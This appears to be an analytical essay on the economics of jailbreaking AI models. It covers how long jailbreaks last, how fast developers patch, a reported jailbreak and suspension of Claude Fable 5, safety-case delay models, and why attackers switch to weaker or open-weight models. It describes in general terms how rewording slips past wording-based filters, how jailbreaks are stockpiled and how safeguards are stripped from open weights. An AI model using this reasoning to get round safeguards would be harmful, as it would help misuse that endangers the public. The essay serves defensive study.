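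Honest applicants can fail without learning why. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes being refused after passing Persona's check, and the company replied that it allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI now says some people may get another attempt, but its support staff still can't overturn a decision. The programme is not available in every region. OpenAI has also removed access from some approved individuals because of an error in its own verification process, and asked them to apply again.

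An approved account could be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak, since the developer has already reduced the refusals. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The checks are probably a serious obstacle to a novice with no professional record in security. They offer less protection against a qualified person who passes every check honestly and later misuses the access. The developer then has to rely on its remaining filters and logs.

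## How long does a jailbreak keep working?

Bans do little to someone who already has a working jailbreak, so the developer has to make the jailbreak itself fail. The sooner it fails, the fewer answers share the discovery cost. If a jailbreak costs *F* to find and lasts *L* days, and its owner asks *u* questions a day, discovery adds

*F* / (*u* · *L*)

to the cost of each answer. At $300 and five questions a day, that is $60 if the developer patches the jailbreak after one day, $2 after 30 days and 25 cents after 240.

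Red-teamers work from a prepared list, so they can ask every question on the first day, before any patch. An attacker who knew every question in advance could do the same. But in a hypothetical example by Clymer and colleagues, where the developer patches every 24 hours, a real attacker might get only a few answers from each jailbreak, because the rest of the project takes up most of the attacker's time. Someone who had to consult the model on 100 consecutive days would need up to 100 jailbreaks, costing $30,000 at $300 each. If patches came monthly, four jailbreaks would be enough, costing $1,200.

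### Public jailbreaks in 2023

The most detailed measurements of how long jailbreaks last are three years old and concern much weaker safeguards. *Do Anything Now* found that one of the most effective prompts it studied had been online for more than 240 days. It also tested prompts from the main jailbreaking communities on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The average success rate barely changed between the March and June versions, from 68.5 to 67.1 per cent, but fell to 10.3 per cent on the November version.

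A jailbreak method can keep working long after a particular prompt that uses it has stopped. The November version refused even simple sums when they came with a known jailbreak, which suggests that its safeguard responded mainly to the wording of the jailbreak rather than to the request. Small changes of wording got past the safeguard and raised the success rate of the best prompt from 47.7 to as much as 85.7 per cent. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to improve on the original, which would cost less than 20 cents if each took one query at 2 cents.

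Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, used jailbreaks from the same year to test how quickly a filter goes out of date. A filter trained on one month of data and then left unchanged missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels, cut the share it missed over the whole period from 4 to 0.3 per cent. Both of these figures are for a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless query in 1,000.

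Those results favour the defender, because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the filter or try to evade it. Their data also came from public collections, in which new jailbreaks tend to resemble old ones. A filter that learns from its own decisions can't correct itself if it labels an entirely new kind of jailbreak as harmless. A private, unusual jailbreak could therefore keep working much longer than a popular one.

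### How fast developers patch now

A developer can retrain a filter much more often than the model it protects. Piet and colleagues say that refusal training often lags behind the latest jailbreaks by months, because retraining a leading model is slow and expensive. A new filter also reaches every user of a hosted model at once. By contrast, *Aftershock* (2026) found that fixes for flaws in Linux, which Android is built on, took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone.

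No developer publishes how long it takes to fix jailbreaks. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe ones as soon as it confirms their severity. It also says it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that have no near-term fix because they exploit some basic ability of the model.

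Even a fast patch has no effect on answers the model has already given. *Rapid Response* (2024) concludes that quick patching suits harms where each failure does little damage, such as a single scam email, but may be inadequate where one reply can contribute directly to a disaster.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented patch of 2026 followed a government order. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

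Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. An export-control order followed, which Anthropic says it received at 5:21 that afternoon. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

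The two sides disagree about what happened just before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks also said the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a Fox Business article, cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

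On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that trigger the filter.

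The jailbreak was usable on the public model for three days at most. The 18 days between the order and the lifting of the controls are a poor guide to how fast Anthropic can patch, because the company was negotiating with the government throughout and nobody could misuse the model while it was off.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic called the technique narrow. In its tests, several other models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If those results are right, the answers Amazon obtained were of almost no use to an attacker, because another model would have provided them without a jailbreak.

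The administration was more worried about how easily the safeguards had failed. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that foreign adversaries could do whatever American researchers had done. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, agreed that the bypass was easy, but Fortune reports that she thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Alex Stamos, another security expert, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

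The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak produced, although much of it comes from the company or a reviewer it chose. It doesn't show how much further the same technique could have gone. The AI Security Institute had separately spent days getting only partway through a multi-step attack, which suggests that going further would have been hard, but it used a different method.

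### What the episode cost

Customers had no access to the model for nearly three weeks. When it returned, its new filter blocked more harmless coding requests, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model would not answer basic biology questions. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this hurt users.

The lasting financial damage to Anthropic seems to have been small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) lowered its estimate of the chance that the company would go public by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's value after going public fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's figures, but Anthropic did go public in November. Business Standard's *Anthropic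 warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar orders could follow and seriously harm its reputation.

The jailbreak was therefore expensive for the developer even though it was almost worthless to attackers. That gives companies a reason to patch quickly, and perhaps also to avoid hearing about jailbreaks.

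### When waiting pays

An attacker with a working jailbreak may not want to use it immediately. If it survives until a more capable model comes out, it may be worth more then. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, models this choice. It assumes that the chance that the jailbreak still works halves every *h* months. It also assumes that each doubling of model capability, which takes *τ* months, adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. Compared with using the jailbreak now, waiting Δ months is worth

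2^(−Δ/*h*) · (1 + Δ/*τ*)

on average. The chance of survival shrinks at a constant rate of ln 2/*h* a month. The value of a working jailbreak grows at a rate of 1/(*τ* + Δ), which slows as time passes. Waiting pays until the two rates are equal, so the best wait is

max(0, *h*/ln 2 − *τ*)

The essay sets *τ* to 4.3 months, the recent doubling time that the research organisation METR measured for the length of tasks AI models can complete.

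| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Average value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

If a jailbreak's half-life is less than about three months, an attacker does better to use it at once than to wait. If the half-life is six months, waiting raises the average value by only 22 per cent and carries a 40 per cent chance of getting nothing, so a risk-averse attacker might still use it at once.

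The last row is close to what has been observed for software vulnerabilities. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 vulnerabilities that their finders had kept secret. According to Federal Times, the vulnerabilities stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and a working exploit took a median of 22 days to build. Governments can therefore stockpile exploits and expect many of them to work years later.

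The essay argues that well-funded groups may be stockpiling jailbreaks too, in which case the attacks seen so far make safeguards look stronger than they are. It gives no example of a stockpiled jailbreak, and nobody has measured *h* for current models.

Jailbreaks may also not have a steady half-life, because many fail together when a new model comes out. In the tests Hall describes, 91 known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 worked on Fable 5 at launch. If all 11 were among the 91, 12 per cent are known to have survived the change. An attacker who saved an Opus 4.8 jailbreak for Fable 5 would then have come out ahead, on average, only if Fable 5's help was worth more than eight times as much as Opus 4.8's.

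The essay's model also leaves out what the attacker could do without a jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that reveals it today is useless because every scanner finds it. If freely available models stay a fixed number of months behind the best ones, the advantage from jailbreaking the best one doesn't grow under the essay's assumptions. Waiting then adds risk but no value, except for someone whose project needs an ability that no model has yet.

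### Would a low-resource attacker wait?

Holding a jailbreak in reserve makes sense only if replacing it would be expensive. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding one at $58 to $278 for the less protected models, so an attacker could save at most a few hundred dollars by waiting to use it. A replacement might cost far more for the best-protected models, but few people with small budgets have a jailbreak for those models.

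A stored jailbreak also needs testing, and each test gives the provider a chance to notice it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. A well-funded group can hold several jailbreaks and accept that some will fail, but a novice with only one can't spread the risk. The novice also gains nothing by saving a public jailbreak that other people are already using.

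An attacker's personal circumstances also shorten the wait. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of six months, and its owner has an even chance every six months of losing interest, running out of money or getting caught. The combined half-life is then three months, and the best wait is practically zero. The model therefore fits states and organised groups better than people with little money, who should usually act at once.

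### Reporting a jailbreak or publishing it

People who find a jailbreak and don't intend to misuse it can keep quiet, tell the developer or publish it. Publishing alerts the developer but also lets any attacker use the jailbreak until the developer patches it. Suppose five attackers have found the same jailbreak independently, and another 500 would use it if somebody published it.

| What the finder does | Developer's fix | Days of use, added up over all attackers |
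|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | After a year | 1,825 |
| Publishes | After 2 days | 1,010 |
| Publishes | After 18 days | 9,090 |
| Reports privately | After 18 days | 90 |

In this case, publishing the jailbreak does less harm than telling no one only if the developer fixes it in less than four days. Reporting it privately to the developer is much better than either, if the developer acts on the report.

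Developers often make private reporting difficult. An AI Frontiers article found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies require confidentiality agreements in their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, wrote to SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The article suggests that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging such reports, because a written record could later help prove negligence.

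Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing a date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and his co-author, Adam Gleave, want an independent clearing house to handle reports for the whole industry. It would notify every affected developer at once, give them a limited time to fix the problem before publication, and publish how long each model's fixes took.

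Private reports may be more useful for jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart estimated that the chance of someone else finding the same software vulnerability was only about 5.7 per cent a year, so a fix often removes one that no other attacker knew about. Many people who look for jailbreaks start from the same public techniques, so duplicate discoveries are probably more common, and fixing a jailbreak would take it away from more attackers. But if a jailbreak can't be fixed soon, the publication deadline may pass before a patch is ready, and the finder again has to choose between keeping quiet and publishing it.

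## How much delay would make a novice give up?

Filters, bans and patches all slow attackers down. How much harm this prevents depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the reduction in harm. Their calculation is part of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a stated threshold. The AI Security Institute, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper with Clymer, explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the hard part is using red-team results to decide whether to release a model. The calculation helps with this by converting the red team's hours into expected harm.

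### From lost hours to expected harm

The calculation starts with *f*(*t*), the probability density of the time *t* that a novice is willing to spend on an attempt. The area under *f*(*t*) beyond ten weeks, for example, is the share of novices who would work for more than ten weeks. Experts on the threat estimate *f*(*t*) by judgement. They also estimate *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*), the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds without an AI assistant. Tests of the assistant's dangerous abilities help them estimate *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*), the same chance with an assistant that answers everything.

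If novices make *a* attempts a year and each success causes damage *D*, the expected annual harm without the assistant is

*R*ₙₒₙₑ = *aD* ∫ *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*

where the integral runs over all times from zero upwards. It averages the chance of success over novices with different amounts of patience. (The published equation has *p*ₚᵣₑ here, evidently a misprint. It would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unguarded one, and the assistant could then never appear to add any harm.)

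With a safeguarded assistant, the expected harm is

*R*ₚₒₛₜ = *aD* ∫ *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*

and the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds, is

*U* = *R*ₚₒₛₜ − *R*ₙₒₙₑ

The red team supplies the link between *p*ₚᵣₑ and *p*ₚₒₛₜ. Its members try to get answers to a prepared set of harmful requests, and the developer records *E*(*r*), the total time they have spent evading safeguards by the time they have *r* answers. A novice who makes *Q* requests a week to an unguarded assistant reaches request *r* after *r*/*Q* weeks. Safeguards delay that point by *E*(*r*), so

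*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

Under this equation, safeguards delay what a novice can eventually learn but don't limit it, so they prevent harm only if the novice gives up first.

### Seven hours or four weeks

As an invented example, suppose that novices make 100 attempts a year and that the time before they give up follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 weeks. The share still working after *t* weeks is then e^(−*t*/8). Suppose also that a novice who keeps working is certain to succeed after 10 weeks with an unguarded assistant and after 30 weeks without one, and that a working week is 40 hours.

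| | Weeks needed | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 2.4 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 28.7 |
| Safeguards add 7 hours once | 10.2 | 28.0 |
| Safeguards add 4 weeks | 14 | 17.4 |

AISI's experts needed about seven hours to jailbreak the newer model in their best-known comparison. A delay of that length prevents only 2 per cent of the successes, while a four-week delay prevents 39 per cent. If people's patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of eight weeks, a delay of *d* weeks prevents a share 1 − e^(−*d*/8) of successes, however long the project is. A delay therefore has to be a sizeable fraction of people's patience before it matters.

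Once safeguards add 20 weeks, the assistant saves no time and the novice does better to ignore it. Longer delays therefore can't reduce the number of successes below the 2.4 that would happen without the assistant, although the published equation has no such lower limit.

### A delay on every request

A novice who has to get past the safeguards again for each answer loses far more time than one who finds a jailbreak and reuses it. If the ten-week project needs 50 answers, even a short delay on each one adds up.

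| Delay | Total | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours once | 7 hours | 2% |
| 1 hour per answer | 50 hours | 14% |
| 3 hours per answer | 150 hours | 37% |
| 7 hours per answer | 350 hours | 67% |

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains one of the few measurements of this kind, from the company's public contest in February 2025. The four people who answered all eight questions needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Even with a method that had worked on seven questions, they needed at least three hours of active effort for the eighth.

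If a novice in the example spent 50 hours on the first eight answers and three hours on each of the other 42, the total of 176 hours would prevent 42 per cent of successes. If the method instead worked on everything after the first 50 hours, the safeguards would prevent 14 per cent. Both results apply to people as skilled as the contest winners, facing an early filter that Anthropic never put into production. But they suggest that the time needed for each further answer can matter more than the time needed to find the jailbreak, which is what AISI's published times measure.

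### Pricing a ban in hours

Clymer and colleagues add hours to a tester's recorded time for each ban, because actually banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. A separate team needs to set this penalty only once for each set of identity checks, and experts adjust its result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

In the example, if a novice loses six accounts to bans and takes five hours to replace each one, the bans add 30 hours and prevent 9 per cent of successes. If the novice can buy each replacement in ten minutes, the six bans add one hour and prevent 0.3 per cent.

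Time is a poor measure of some of these obstacles. Buying accounts takes money rather than hours, and a novice with $30,000 can also pay somebody else to search for a jailbreak, in which case counting only the novice's own hours overstates the obstacle. A warning that the company may call the police takes only a minute to read but could end the attempt. The equations can include fear only if the developer converts it into an equivalent number of hours, which would be guesswork.

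The calculation also treats all hours alike, regardless of when they occur. Someone who loses the first seven hours to refusals may conclude that the project is hopeless, but the same person might not mind losing seven hours in the ninth week. Because the calculation fixes each novice's patience in advance, it leaves out the possibility that early frustration shortens that patience or early success extends it.

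### After a universal jailbreak appears

Safeguards that work at launch may fail later, because many more people look for weaknesses once a model is public. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated a sudden universal jailbreak that makes every safeguard useless. Novices start their projects at random dates, and those who have already started when the jailbreak appears keep their progress. For each of them, the simulation finds the point at which a user of an unguarded assistant would have had the same chance of success, and continues from there at the unguarded speed.

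With the example settings, the annual risk crossed the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. The hypothetical developer promises to fix its safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing that risk is heading for the threshold, so it would act in time. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on settings they chose for illustration. The time available to respond also depends on how close the risk already was to the threshold. If safeguards hold successes at 17.4 a year, as in the four-week example, a threshold of 18 leaves much less time than a threshold of 28.

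In practice, a developer may take longer than a month to respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its filters within one to ten days, but might need weeks or months if an attack exposed a fundamental weakness. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that jailbreaks found through its bounty and by outside testers had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, but it didn't say how long.

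A developer can respond quickly only if it notices the failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's biological filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used. The lapse did not expose an unfiltered model to the general public, because outside vendors had vetted these people, though often poorly. But it does undermine the safety case's premise that the safeguards stay on.

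The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't prompt any new attempts. A widely publicised jailbreak might, if people who had ruled out trying came to believe they now had a chance.

### How often a jailbreak is available

In its 2025 report, Anthropic used a simpler measure than the simulation's. It predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10–20% of days. By February 2026, the company knew of no such jailbreak since the filters launched in May 2025, which is better than it had predicted. Its contractors search private forums for jailbreaks, but Anthropic acknowledges that finding none could mean the contractors failed to get in.

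A jailbreak that works on one day in five can be harmless or dangerous, depending on how those days are spread over the year. Suppose the ten-week project needs help on 50 separate working days. If the jailbreak works on randomly chosen days, the project takes about 50 weeks, longer than it would without any AI. If it works for 73 days in a row, or a fifth of the time, and then fails for the rest of the year, a novice who starts promptly has time to finish.

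### Projects that need only a few answers

All of these calculations assume that a novice needs help over a long period. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from making more. They acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and leave fast-moving threats to future work.

Anthropic makes a similar assumption about biological weapons, where it expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It admits it isn't sure of this, and says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

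Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, argues against this assumption in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report. He agrees that sustained help is more dangerous than a single exchange, but points out that a person may be stuck on only one or a few specific problems, which one exchange could solve. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this some support, saying that the processes involved often have at least one bottleneck step.

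Suppose that, in the example, a single answer from the AI accounts for the whole difference between 30 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with it. A seven-hour delay in getting that answer would still prevent only 2 per cent of successes, and the novice would have no further requests to delay. The strongest case for deterrence by delay therefore depends on projects having many steps that each need the assistant. Experts have a view on whether weapons projects have many such steps, but the published reports withhold the details for safety reasons, so outsiders can't check that view.

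### Guessing how long people persist

The distribution of patience is the hardest input to measure, because few people have tried to build such weapons and those who gave up after three weeks mostly left no record. The table compares three distributions, each with a mean of 8 weeks, for the same ten-week project.

| How long novices persist | 7 hours added | 4 weeks added | 20 weeks added |
|---|---|---|---|
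| Exponential | 2% prevented | 39% | 92% |
| Most stop between 6 and 10 weeks | 13% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| A few continue for years | 2% | 33% | 78% |

(The second row is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 weeks. In the third, the share still working after *t* weeks is (1 + *t*/8)^(−2), so about 1 novice in 200 is still going after two years.)

So even if the average is eight weeks, a four-week delay could stop nearly everyone or only a third. The most stubborn people matter most because they are the most likely to finish a long project. Experts in a survey might give a reasonable average and still misjudge this small group.

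The success curves are easier to study, though still uncertain. Anthropic had people spend two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon, some using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards and others using only the internet. Those with the model scored 63 per cent on the graders' checklist, and those without it scored 25 per cent. All of them made critical errors that would have made their plans fail. A plan's score doesn't measure how many more weeks of work would lead to success, which is what we need to know for *p*ₚᵣₑ.

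Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest pessimistic estimates as one remedy, but warn that excessive pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. Anthropic gave no number in its 2025 report, saying that no solid real-world statistics exist to base one on. The company instead asks whether its safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. This avoids false precision, but it doesn't establish how large an obstacle has to be before people give up.

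### Experts in place of novices

The safety case uses experts' times as a lower limit on novices' times. To make that reasonable, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large bonuses for success and gives them no shares in the company. They may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. They can start with the easiest requests, while a novice has to follow the order the project requires.

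The testers also get feedback that a novice would not have. In one version of the test, they can submit an answer every five minutes and learn its score. Such feedback helps a great deal. On the sixth question in Anthropic's contest, the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader. A novice without a grader might have stopped at a wrong answer or kept searching after finding a right one.

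These conditions make the estimate cautious only if the red team is good enough. Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's August 2026 report that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, and doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what is possible. A developer that relied on a weaker team would overestimate the delay, and one skilled outsider could then make the estimate worthless by publishing a method the team had missed.

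Publication also breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. When one person publishes a jailbreak, others no longer have to search for it, so later attempts are quicker and the average number of successes rises. If attempts only tended to succeed or fail together, bad years would be worse but the average would stay the same. Clymer and colleagues account for this by having the red team keep looking for published jailbreaks throughout the deployment, so that its times fall when novices' times do.

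### Bad answers instead of lost time

The equations also ignore the jailbreak tax, since they treat a successfully jailbroken answer as equal to an unguarded one. Sharma and colleagues took the opposite approach in a simple model of their own. A project consists of steps that must all succeed, and the novice gets one try at each. With an unguarded assistant, each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time. With safeguards, the novice has a 60 per cent chance of getting equally good help and a 40 per cent chance of getting half the detail, which lowers the step's success rate to 50 per cent. The average is

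0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps is 7.7 per cent (0.95^50) without safeguards and about 2 in a million (0.77^50) with them. Sharma and colleagues call this a reduction of five orders of magnitude and stress that it is only an illustration.

The huge reduction comes from allowing only one try at each step. If the novice can see that a step has failed and repeat it, 50 steps take about 65 tries with safeguards and 53 without, an increase of 23 per cent. A ten-week project would then take 12.3 weeks, and by the earlier calculation the safeguards would prevent about 25 per cent of successes. The safeguards could make success almost impossible or only slower, depending on whether novices can recognise their failures and have the time and materials to try again. Success is closer to impossible for someone who loses a month's work and scarce materials with each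 failure than for someone debugging a program.

A small 2025 trial suggests that safeguards can limit misuse by making a jailbroken model's answers worse, even if the jailbreak takes no time. Anthropic gave eight people without biology experience a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. They planned how to acquire a virus no better than eight people with only the internet, while eight with an unguarded model did significantly better. The safeguards didn't delay the novices, but they removed most of the benefit of using the model. Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may degrade answers less, and Zhu and colleagues found a year later that the strongest Claude models lost much less accuracy when jailbroken.

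### More attempts and different attackers

Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts and the damage from each success constant, so the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time is needed. Later studies let more factors vary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that AI increased the risk in seven. The number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase, and none was consistently the most important. The study advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

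*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also counts additional attempts. It examines which release conditions would keep the harm from a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year. On some routes to harm, it expects AI to increase both the number of attempts and their success rate.

This could easily outweigh a delay. In the example, safeguards that add four weeks reduce the number of successes to 61 per cent of its original level. If the assistant's reputation led 65 per cent more people to try, the number would return to about that original level. Conversely, safeguards with a strong reputation may stop people from ever starting, and no measurement of time spent on jailbreaks would detect that.

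The people who try may not be novices. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the biological cases Anthropic described in September 2026 involved researchers, whose work could have aided weapons development. A trained biologist would presumably need fewer answers than a novice and spot more of the wrong ones, so the same safeguards would delay the biologist less.

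## Where do attackers go when one model becomes costly?

The delay calculation assumes that a novice either keeps working on a guarded model or gives up. A real attacker can also switch to something with weaker safeguards. The main objection to deterrence by cost is that an attacker faces only the cost of the cheapest option that will do the job, however costly the best-defended model becomes to jailbreak.

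### The cheapest adequate option

Suppose an attacker needs *N* usable answers. Option *i* costs *F*ᵢ to set up and *m*ᵢ per answer, including checking, and a share *a*ᵢ of its answers is good enough to use. The attacker needs *N*/*a*ᵢ answers on average, so the project costs

min over all *i* of (*F*ᵢ + *N* · *m*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ)

where *P*ᵢ is the expected penalty. An option that can't do the job has *a*ᵢ = 0 and an infinite cost, so it drops out.

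The table shows this calculation for 100 usable answers and no penalties. All the inputs are invented except the $1,200. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), which summarises an analysis by Anthropic, gives that figure as the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model.

| Option | Set-up | Per answer | Usable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak provider's model | $300 | $4 | 60% | $967 |
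| Older model with a known jailbreak | $0 | $4 | 30% | $1,333 |
| Open-weight model, safeguards removed | $1,200 | $4 | 60% | $1,867 |
| Web search | $0 | $10 | 40% | $2,500 |
| Human expert | $0 | $150 | 95% | $15,789 |
| Strong provider's model | $20,000 | $4 | 90% | $20,444 |

The attacker pays $967, and still pays that if the strong provider doubles its discovery cost to $40,000. If the weak provider instead raises its discovery cost from $300 to $3,000, the attacker moves to the older model and pays $1,333. The $2,700 increase in discovery cost adds only $366 to what the attacker pays.

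Real providers also differ widely in how hard their models are to jailbreak, as FAR.AI's search showed for Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. An attacker may not even need to switch providers, since far more of the jailbreaks in Hall's catalogue worked on Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.

The open-weight option can also cost less than the table shows. Once someone has removed a model's safeguards and shared the modified model, others pay nothing for the removal. Their total falls to $667, the lowest of any option.

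### When the substitutes are worse

Safeguards add more to the attacker's cost if the task is so hard that only the strong provider's model and the human expert can give usable answers. Without safeguards, the strong provider's model would cost the attacker $444. With them it costs $20,444, so the attacker hires the expert for $15,789, if one will agree to help. The safeguards therefore add more than $15,000 to the cost of the hard task, compared with $523 for the easy task, the difference between $444 and the weak provider's $967.

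A strong safeguard therefore matters most for abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere. Once an open-weight model can do a task, the safeguard loses most of its value for that task, because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, finds a longer gap in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through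 most of 2025. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) also estimates how far behind open models are, by comparing the length of the tasks models can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* does so using 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
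| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks / long simulated attacks | 4 months / just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public / private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months / 8 to 10 months |

Some of the difference comes from when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which it roughly matched. The gap has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. The gap at the open-weight model's release is more useful to a developer asking how long its safeguards will matter, because it measures how long the closed model had no open-weight equal.

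The measured gap also depends on the type of test. AISI's shorter gap comes from 70 separate tasks, and its longer one from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI treats the longer gap as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The larger gap on private benchmarks may mean that some developers tune their models to public tests, in which case public scores overstate what open-weight models can do.

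The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are especially weak at hacking. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched a model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability, so on those tests it was further behind overall than in hacking.

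### An average can hide a sudden jump

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment published in July, tested Kimi K3 on 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs programs inside Chrome. The model never achieved full control of its target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's replies, may explain the gap. If so, filters that block cyber answers also slow the development of substitute models, because they leave other developers less to copy.

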